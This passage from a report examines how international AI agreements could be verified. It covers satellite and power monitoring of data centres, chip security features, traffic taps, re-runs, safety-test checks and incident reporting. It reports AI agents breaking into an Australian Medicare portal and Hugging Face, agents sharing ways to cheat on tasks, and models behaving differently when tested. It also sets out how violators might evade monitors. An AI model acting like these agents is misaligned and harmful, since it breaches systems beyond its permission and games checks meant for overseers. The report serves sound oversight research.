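| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of large cooling towers next to a small building is unusual. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features visible from above.

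Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range detection starts to fail.

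Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites were above 10 MW, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. Even 30 successes out of 30 would be consistent with a method that misses almost one site in ten. They also don't say how many ordinary buildings the classifier mistook for data centres, and a search with many false alarms would need many inspections. They acknowledge that the limit depends on a single study, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers do.

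Electricity records can also help to find data centres, because a data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a new 10 MW customer, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar loads. So do cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 of these with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A 0.1 MW cluster would be hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary businesses. Power records can suggest where to look, but only if the utility shares them, and a state hiding a data centre would have a strong reason to prevent that.

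Two imperfect methods are more useful together if they fail for different reasons. If satellites had a 70% chance of finding a given site and power records had an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one would find it would be 85%. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can refuse them entry to its airspace. Ground sensors are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Whistleblowers may reveal sites that no sensor has found, although a small site has fewer employees who could report it.

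All of this concerns data centres that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They describe the range as very uncertain.

### What a hidden cluster could do

Satellite searches are useful only if clusters too small for them to find are also too small to do much harm. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 290 days to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example, but only about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A Verifier that found the site a month after it started would be too late to stop a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, so it would have to find the building before the chips were running.

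Whether such a run breaks the rules depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals from 2025 whose limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand. The strictest is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would allow runs ten times as large. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, have the highest limits on training but also restrict the speed of any one cluster. The table converts those speed limits into numbers of H100s, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip.

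| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | Time for 10,000 H100-equivalents to reach it | Largest cluster allowed | Licensing or monitoring begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 days | None specified | 10²² FLOP or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | None specified | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years | 10,000 H100s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 100 H100s |
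| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 1,000 H100s |

Satellites would be most useful for the prohibitions in the last two proposals. They can reliably find clusters down to about the largest size that Miotti and colleagues allow, and Aguirre's limit is ten times higher. The licensing rules in both proposals apply to much smaller clusters, which satellites would probably miss. Satellites would also miss serious violations of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would exceed the largest training run the treaty allows in 29 days, but it would draw only 1 MW, a tenth of what satellites can reliably find.

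### Why a fixed threshold weakens over time

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold and also make violators harder to find. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP when the parties sign an agreement prohibiting training runs of that size, and the compute it requires then halves every year. (This rate is illustrative, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate one.) At first, a violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 290 days to train a model with that capability. After a little more than three years, 10²⁵ FLOP is enough, and the same cluster needs 29 days.

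If the parties leave the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, anyone can develop the dangerous capability without breaking the agreement. If they lower it to 10²⁵ FLOP, they have to find much smaller clusters, because 1,000 H100-equivalents can now do in 290 days what once took 10,000 of them. A cluster of 1,000 draws about 1 MW, and satellites are unlikely to find it.

Better hardware has a similar effect. Ten thousand H100s draw 10 MW, but newer chips that did twice as much computing per watt would need only 5 MW for the same capacity. Splitting training across several sites would make each site smaller still.

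Chip tracking is less sensitive to these changes because it follows each chip, whatever the size of its cluster. It would become more expensive, since more parties could violate an agreement and a smuggler would need fewer chips. But a register that governments started when only large clusters mattered would still be useful once small ones mattered too. The chips it missed would become more dangerous as better algorithms let their owners do more with them.

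## Can known data centres be checked without exposing secrets?

Once a Verifier knows where a data centre is, it has to find out what the chips inside are doing. The owner has good reasons to keep that private. The chips hold the owner's AI models, and anyone who copied a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could run the model. The chips also process unreleased code and customers' messages, and some may do military work.

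Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how a Verifier could check this work without seeing it. Theirs is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review. It covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months, so its methods could miss smaller jobs. To be confident that all large-scale computing follows the rules, a Verifier has to establish four things:

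- The Prover did its declared work as claimed.
- The declared work follows the rules. For example, a new model passed the required safety tests.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The Prover has no large undeclared data centres.

A violator has to defeat only one of these checks and will probably choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but undeclared work only 40% of the time, the chance of catching a careful violator is 40%. A 40% chance would not deter even the chip-dependent party in the earlier example, which complied only if the chance of detection was at least 50%.

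At a known data centre, the Verifier mainly needs to know that the Prover did what it declared and nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check this.

| Route | What the Verifier receives | What stays secret | What both sides must trust | What was missing in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the work, or a pass or fail | Models, data and code | The AI chips, and so their designers and manufacturers | Features strong enough to resist a state, and software to identify the models and data in use |
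| Network taps | The result of comparing traffic with the declaration | The traffic | The taps, and the separate chips that analyse the traffic | Suitable taps, and a way to work out from traffic what a cluster did |
| Sensors and re-runs | Power readings, and whether samples of the work could be reproduced | Models, data and code | The sensors, and a secure cluster for the re-runs | Accurate models of power use, and reliable tests for fabricated records |

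### Security features inside the chips

Some AI chips already have the basic features needed to check data centres without exposing secrets. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which then controls how the chip behaves. Confidential computing runs an agreed program on encrypted data and hides that data even from the machine's owner.

If the Verifier wants to test a model, both sides first inspect the testing program. The Prover then supplies the encrypted model, and the Verifier supplies encrypted questions. The chip runs the program and signs the result. The Verifier learns whether the model passed but never sees its weights, and the Prover never sees the questions. The UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

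The system software would sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model, so that declared work could be confirmed. A Prover might withhold some certificates, so the chip would also keep a count of jobs that the Prover couldn't alter. If the chip had counted 50 jobs and the Prover produced 48 certificates, the Verifier would ask about the other two.

These records would come directly from the chip that did the work, while the other two routes require the Verifier to infer the work from outside. But the Verifier would rely on the Prover's own chips, which may come from a company in the Prover's country. The security record of such features is also mixed. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's products of this type. Engineers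 usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A Verifier could take apart a random sample of chips, scan each layer with an electron microscope and look for hidden functions. But the company would have to disclose its chip design, and nobody has a finished method for confirming that a scanned chip matches the design on file.

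Meters that count a chip's operations would take years to introduce. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate from *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) that secure versions of such mechanisms would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. According to Ansari, it may be enough for tampering to leave traces an inspector can find, as with nuclear inspections, even if the hardware can't prevent all tampering.

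### Recording the traffic

The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, so their traffic contains a lot of information about the work. Baker and colleagues would log random samples of this traffic using network taps, devices that record data as it passes along a cable. Separate chips that both sides had secured would then compare the logs with the Prover's declaration.

Taps between individual chips would record the most, but those connections carry about a terabyte per second and use proprietary technology, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Connections between servers are slower and easier to tap, but they carry less of the relevant traffic. A tap there that stored everything would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about 10 seconds, so the taps would only take samples. If the traffic is encrypted, the Prover also has to share its keys with the chips that analyse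 it. Baker and colleagues call this analysis an unsolved problem, because no method can yet confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

The Prover also needs protection from the taps, which could be built to spy or to cause damage. Both sides could agree on one simple, public design, watch the devices being made, and take a random sample apart.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), puts the tap at the edge of the data centre instead. All data entering or leaving would pass through a gateway, and the check would have four steps:

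1. The gateway computes a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short digital fingerprint. Different data would give a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
2. The Verifier stores the hashes, and the Prover stores the data.
3. The Verifier later picks some hashes at random. The Prover has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which confirms that it gives the same hashes.
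4. The facility re-runs the computation to see whether the declared model turns the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs.

The Verifier doesn't have to check every record. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false one, by the same formula as for a chip register.

Both sides still have to know that the gateway works properly. Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters, passive components that divide the light in a fibre, so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. One splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything sent to the Verifier, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes leave. Other splitters let each side watch the parts that the other controls without being able to interfere with them.

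The gateway also sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the parts of their headers that a sender can normally choose, because a sender could hide messages in the timing or the headers. Some of the new header values must be unpredictable, or attackers could easily hijack the connections. To generate these values, each side commits to a secret number, both sides then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them, so neither side controls the result.

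The gateway would make it harder to get the results of hidden computing out of the building, but only if inspectors could rule out every other connection. It wouldn't detect the computing itself. The largest remaining gap is that AI outputs are hard to reproduce exactly, so the Verifier has to accept small differences, which could carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making AI outputs exactly reproducible would close most of the gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software intended to do this with little loss of speed.

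The complete device is still a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000 megabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at the higher speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Re-running samples of the work

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. A Verifier can pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the declared training from the earlier one and see whether the result is close to the later one. For a model already in use, the Verifier can regenerate a random sample of the answers given to users. The Prover's checkpoints, code and data would stay inside a secure cluster, and the Verifier would learn only whether the results matched.

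Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints. Re-running 30 of them, chosen at random, takes about 3% of the original computing. If 10% of the segments are false, there is a 96% chance that the 30 include at least one of them. If only one segment is false, the chance is 3%, so Baker and colleagues would add tests that need little computing and cover every segment.

A successful re-run also doesn't prove that the Prover produced the record as it claims. Further checks, such as having the two sides choose the order of the training data at random, can make a record harder to fabricate. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested some of these checks, but Baker and colleagues consider the experimental evidence limited. A random order isn't possible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement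 learning.

### Accounting for the rest of the computing

Re-running declared work can't reveal work that the Prover never declared. For that, the Verifier has to compare the time the chips were active with the time the declared work should have taken. Electricity meters on each server can show the active time, and the Verifier can estimate the rest:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (top speed of one chip in FLOP per hour × share of that speed achieved)

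The difficult part is establishing what share of their top speed the chips achieve. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The Verifier assumes that they achieve 40% of their top speed, and the Prover declares 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work, which accounts for all the chip-hours. But if the chips actually achieved 50%, the declared work took only 80% of the time. The other 20% would allow about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work, more than twice the largest training run allowed by Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

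To be safe, the Verifier could assume 50%, but an honest Prover that achieved 40% could not then explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a Prover run its chips more efficiently, possibly with compensation. They also suggest checking how power use changes over time. Different kinds of work draw power differently, so this would help reveal whether the chips did something else in the unexplained hours.

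Sensors are simpler than AI chips, and a Verifier can buy them from suppliers it trusts. But the most precise monitoring would need millions of them, one for every chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Baker and colleagues therefore think monitoring from outside suits agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

### A data centre that both sides can trust

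Re-running work and analysing traffic both require a place to examine confidential material. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, jointly verified data centre, which would provide one.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, which they call a trusted cluster. The Verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, so it can trust the results. The Prover controls the room around them, where it supervises the operators, blocks radio signals, checks people for storage devices as they leave, and limits the data that goes out. The Prover can let confidential material in because it can see how little comes out. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion.

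Neither side has to trust the other under this arrangement, but each must trust its own guards, because a bribed guard could let information out. Baker and colleagues point out that companies already accept this risk in their own data centres.

It is still undecided who should run the tests. A fixed program reveals the least but can't investigate an unexpected result. Human auditors can investigate one, but they remember what they see. AI auditors could also investigate, and the parties could erase their memory afterwards, but Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI systems would be reliable enough.

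The Verifier can most easily reproduce a Prover's work on the same type of chip, but that chip may come from a manufacturer in the Prover's country. The Verifier could depend less on that manufacturer by having the Prover convert the code to run on other chips, then comparing the results.

Harack and colleagues think that serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable within a few years. That is sooner than the five and a half to eight years estimated for secure meters inside chips. The main reason is probably that their scheme adds separate devices to data centres, so it wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of AI chips. Neither estimate is based on building a complete system.

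### Detecting hidden training on one chip

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested power monitoring by clamping a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of current. The probe measures current from outside the cable, so it needs no readings from the chip. The AI work used a model with 168 million parameters.

Kimpson first recorded a baseline of the declared work, which consisted of idling, processing users' prompts and generating answers. Kimpson then fitted a detector to this baseline, using 25 features of the current in each five-second window and no examples of model training. The detector raised an alarm if at least three of five consecutive windows differed too much from the baseline.

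On a separate test day, the chip alternated between declared work and 192 episodes of hidden training, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. Kimpson left out four episodes that the recording cut short and counts all of the other 188 as detected, including 47 in which an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the remaining 141, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and the chip was idle at the time. The chip spent only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours answering users. The detector raised no alarms in that half hour, which is a good result, but Kimpson estimates that it is also compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour.

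Kimpson cites two earlier studies from 2026 that instead taught their detectors with labelled examples of training and other work: *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp) and *Detecting Hidden ML Training with Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari).

| Study | Signal | What the detector learned from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, measured outside the chip | Examples of training and other work | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar families of models |
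| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chips themselves, across nine types | Examples of training and other work | 98% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Current, measured outside one chip | Declared work only | All 188 scored episodes of hidden training detected |

The methods can't be ranked from these results because the tests were different. Rahman and Tajdari covered the widest range of chips, but their method requires the Verifier to trust readings from the Prover's hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp's external sensor avoids that problem, but their detectors worked less well when Kimpson applied them to the new recordings. One version caught all three of the best-hidden training runs but also labelled every window of declared prompt-reading as training. Another rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the three runs.

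Disguising training can make it harder to detect. Against some disguises that the detectors had not learned from, detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study. In Gargiulo and Kulp's, it fell to between 48% and 88%, although a second test raised it back to at least 98%. Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows under five types of disguise. But these five did not include the type that caused the most trouble in the earlier studies, and nobody adapted them to evade this detector.

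In the earlier studies, an alarm means that the chip appears to be training a model, whereas in Kimpson's it means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. These alarms are correct if the agreement requires the Prover to declare everything, but the Verifier would still have to find out what the work was.

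### Why the baseline has to be honest

Kimpson's method depends on a baseline recorded on the Prover's chip, where the Prover controls the software. If the baseline accidentally leaves out some declared work, the mistake will usually be obvious. When Kimpson left out idling and prompt-reading, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day.

A corrupted baseline is more dangerous. If the chip does some training while the Verifier records the supposedly permitted work, the detector can classify training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so it appears to work perfectly.

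The Verifier therefore needs to witness the recording and be sure that no training is taking place. Afterwards, it can have the chip run some training openly to confirm that the detector raises an alarm. In one of Kimpson's tests, a working detector flagged all of this known training and a faulty one flagged 0.17%. But some faulty detectors recognised ordinary training and missed training that looked more like declared work, so the Verifier would need to test both kinds.

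The baseline also has to cover more than one day. A baseline built from about four minutes of one run wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The full baseline, built from several sessions, was much more stable across the four days on which Kimpson recorded the model generating answers.

### From one chip to a large site

A large data centre would be a much harder test. If 100,000 chips each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the Verifier would receive about 11,000 an hour. Since a large training run would use thousands of chips, the Verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised alarms at once. That might work well, but an experiment with one chip can't show how often innocent causes, such as a software update, would trigger many alarms together.

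The declared work at a commercial site would also be more varied, since the site may run many models under changing demand, whereas Kimpson's chip ran one small model. The baseline would have to include every type of declared work, and a broader baseline might make hidden training harder to distinguish from that work. Kimpson did not test this, or whether one sensor could monitor several chips. A companion study with Baker and Graham, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), did detect hidden training at the scale of a data centre, but in simulated power data.

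Ansari rates some cruder checks as usable today, including cloud companies' billing records and power meters for a whole site. The billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. They would help with a cooperative company, but a state checking a rival would have to trust records that the rival's companies keep. The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but Ansari finds that there is no independent technical mechanism for checking the figure a developer reports.

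Because the technical routes are unfinished, Baker and colleagues add three that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of these requires much new technology. A large AI project involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs. But if the data centre also had taps and sensors, the group would have to include people who could defeat them, which would increase the number of people who might reveal the project.

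## Can promises about safety tests, research limits and incident reports be checked?

One inspector can count the chips in a building, and another can check the count. Promises to test a model before releasing it, to avoid certain kinds of research, or to report serious incidents are harder to check because the party that made the promise has the evidence first. A company sees its test results before anyone else does. A banned discovery may be a few lines of code, and an incident may appear only in the logs of the company whose system caused it.

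### Did the company release the model it tested?

Suppose an agreement lets a company release a model only if the model passes a test for dangerous biological knowledge. The Verifier needs to know that the company released the model it tested, that the tester ran the test properly, and that a model that passes lacks this knowledge. If these three conditions are independent and the Verifier is 90% sure of each, it can be only about 73% sure of all three.

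Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the company's own report of the result provides very little confidence by itself. Even an honest report may describe a system that no longer exists. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a name such as GPT-4o refers to a service with many parts, including the model's weights, its standing instructions and the filters that block misuse. The provider can change any of them and keep the name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

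To see how often such services change, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request repeatedly to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 responses. Each response carried a code that, according to OpenAI, identifies the configuration behind it. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223. Four of the names included a date and supposedly referred to fixed versions, but even these returned between 37 and 163 codes each. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, so a new code might reflect a different server and no change in the model's behaviour. Outsiders therefore can't use the codes to confirm a model's identity, and the result doesn't show that OpenAI swapped one model for another.

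Secure hardware could show whether the model that was tested is the one in public use. A chip would compute a hash of the model's weights and code during the test and again in public use, and the Verifier would compare the two. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this was one to four years away. The method requires the provider's cooperation, and Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it fails if the provider controls the whole system that signs the hashes. It would also share the security weaknesses of other features built into AI chips.

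An outsider can also check whether a model has changed, without the provider's cooperation, by sending it chosen questions and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a tool that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight questions. Small changes within one model are harder to notice, and a provider that recognises the questions can make the new system answer them as the old one did, so the method is useful for catching changes that nobody tried to hide.

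An agreement would also have to define which changes require a new test. Companies would never finish testing if every new configuration required one, but if only new weights did, a company could pass the test and then switch off a safety filter without retesting.

### What a passed test proves

Even a competent tester with no reason to cheat can run a test badly. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models' hacking skills, had misconfigured a test environment meant to be offline, and the models reached the internet. A Verifier would therefore need to inspect the test environment and logs as well as the score. It would also need to know how hard the tester tried to draw out the model's abilities, since a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe.

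Scher (2026) says in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that their methods are unreliable when a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it has none. A promise to run a named test and disclose the score is therefore easier to verify than a promise that a model is safe. Baker and colleagues similarly say that even if a Verifier can confirm that a model scored below some limit, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger the parties were worried about.

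The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, suggests in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper that evaluation might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development. This would help a treaty that limits training directly, but not one that relies on test results to decide whether training can continue.

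### Limits on research

Better algorithms weaken any limit on chips, so an agreement might also have to ban research into improving algorithms. Scher, who works at MIRI, examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban. He starts from the draft treaty he wrote with colleagues but leaves open exactly which research to prohibit.

Experiments can be very small. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that around half of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Clusters of that size are far too small for satellites to find, and Scher considers them effectively undetectable.

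But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a large scale, so a secret group would eventually want a large cluster to test its discoveries and profit from them. If inspectors reviewed the code for every training run on monitored chips and looked for unfamiliar methods, the group would risk exposure by using those chips, though it could still use hidden ones.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms and sorts them by what they target.

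| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves few physical traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors have to know that they are seeing all the work |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what people use models for | Hidden chips escape the check |
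| The spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for model weights, algorithms and data | Company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, such as having national leaders publicly condemn secret research. Some of the others would be easy to start. For example, an organisation could have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research was under way, though Scher expects this to be ineffective against a highly competent violator. Registering research plans in advance would mostly prevent accidental violations. It would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, because a researcher who skipped registration could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rule.

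Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and automated AI research would make it worse. At present a violator needs both chips and rare experts, of whom there are perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Criminal penalties could discourage many of these experts, and Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls that figure speculative. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a violator may need only the chips.

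Scher also warns that governments could use these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Several of them would let officials read scientists' code, drafts and messages. He ranks the mechanisms by informal judgement, without trials, and is uncertain how easily states could verify a research ban.

### The Medicare portal incident

A case from 2026 shows what can happen when no rule requires a company to report incidents. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

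Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

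Each delay had a different cause, so a deadline for one would not have fixed the others.

| Interval | Length | What a reporting rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery by OpenAI | Up to 54 days | A duty to keep agents' logs and review them within a set time |
| Discovery to notice | At least 29 days | A short deadline that starts at the first credible suspicion, with incomplete reports allowed |
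| Notice to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | A contact point with staff on duty, a severity rating on each report, and a deadline for passing on serious ones |

The duty to look for incidents is easy to overlook, but if the reporting clock started only at discovery, a company could avoid reporting by never searching its logs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian breach during a review that followed the revelation that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American AI company. Without the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the breach.

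Waiting for complete information also leaves the victim exposed in the meantime. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the usual time between detecting a software vulnerability and exploiting it to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI knew of the hole in the portal for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

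The government might not have discovered the breach by itself. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed it. A company that expects nobody else to notice a breach has a reason to stay silent. If it has a 20% chance of being caught, it benefits from reporting only when being caught would harm it more than five times as much as an honest report.

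Outsiders sometimes find an incident before the company discloses it. In late August, two researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents had made to a German-language website for programmers. The agents had used it to share ways of cheating on their tasks. The Next Web reports that the activity dated from May and that OpenAI had known about it for weeks without making it public. OpenAI then acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The researchers could find these edits because they were on a public website, but most of what an agent does leaves no public trail.

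A report can also be prompt but incomplete. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only what its agents had done between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A reporting rule would need to let the investigator, not the company, decide which period and records to examine.

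Australia plans to make reporting compulsory. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law. The review was more cautious than the announcement, recommending only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Head Topics reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which would make honest reporting less risky, but that the length of the reporting period is still unclear.

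An agreement between states would add another delay. Either government would usually have to hear from a company before it could warn the other about that company's model through the US–China incident channel.

### Insiders as a check on all three promises

An employee may know that the company tested one model and released another, that a colleague is running a banned experiment, or that the security team has logged an incident. Members of OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August. With a protected channel to the Australian government, one of them could have reported it four weeks before the company did.

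The chance that somebody reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95% with 300 people and 18% with 20. A violator would choose those 20 for their loyalty, so the real chance would probably be lower than 18%.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false statements. Verifiers would meet staff regularly and in person, and a programme could also offer anonymity and money. If verifiers meet everyone regularly, a meeting doesn't mark anyone out as an informer.

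The best-known precedent for paying whistleblowers comes from finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, so those cases must have brought in more than $6 billion. This is good evidence that money and legal protection lead people to report serious violations. It doesn't show what share of violations they report, and a Verifier would need that figure to estimate the detection probability. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence as unclear.

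The American results may not carry over to a state that jails informers or threatens their relatives. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but that helps only those who can leave. The same programme would then reveal more about a party with independent courts than about a repressive one, which could cheat with less risk of being caught.

Inspectors can interview staff without waiting for anyone to volunteer information. They question people separately, within an agreed scope, and look for contradictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. To guard against misconduct by inspectors, Scher suggests that the employee's own country might oversee the interview. In a repressive state, however, an official in the room could frighten the employee into silence.

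Better lie detection would make interviews more informative. Scher would fund research into it, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse it. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would treat even a weak signal as a reason to investigate further, which is sensible only if nobody treats it as proof of guilt.

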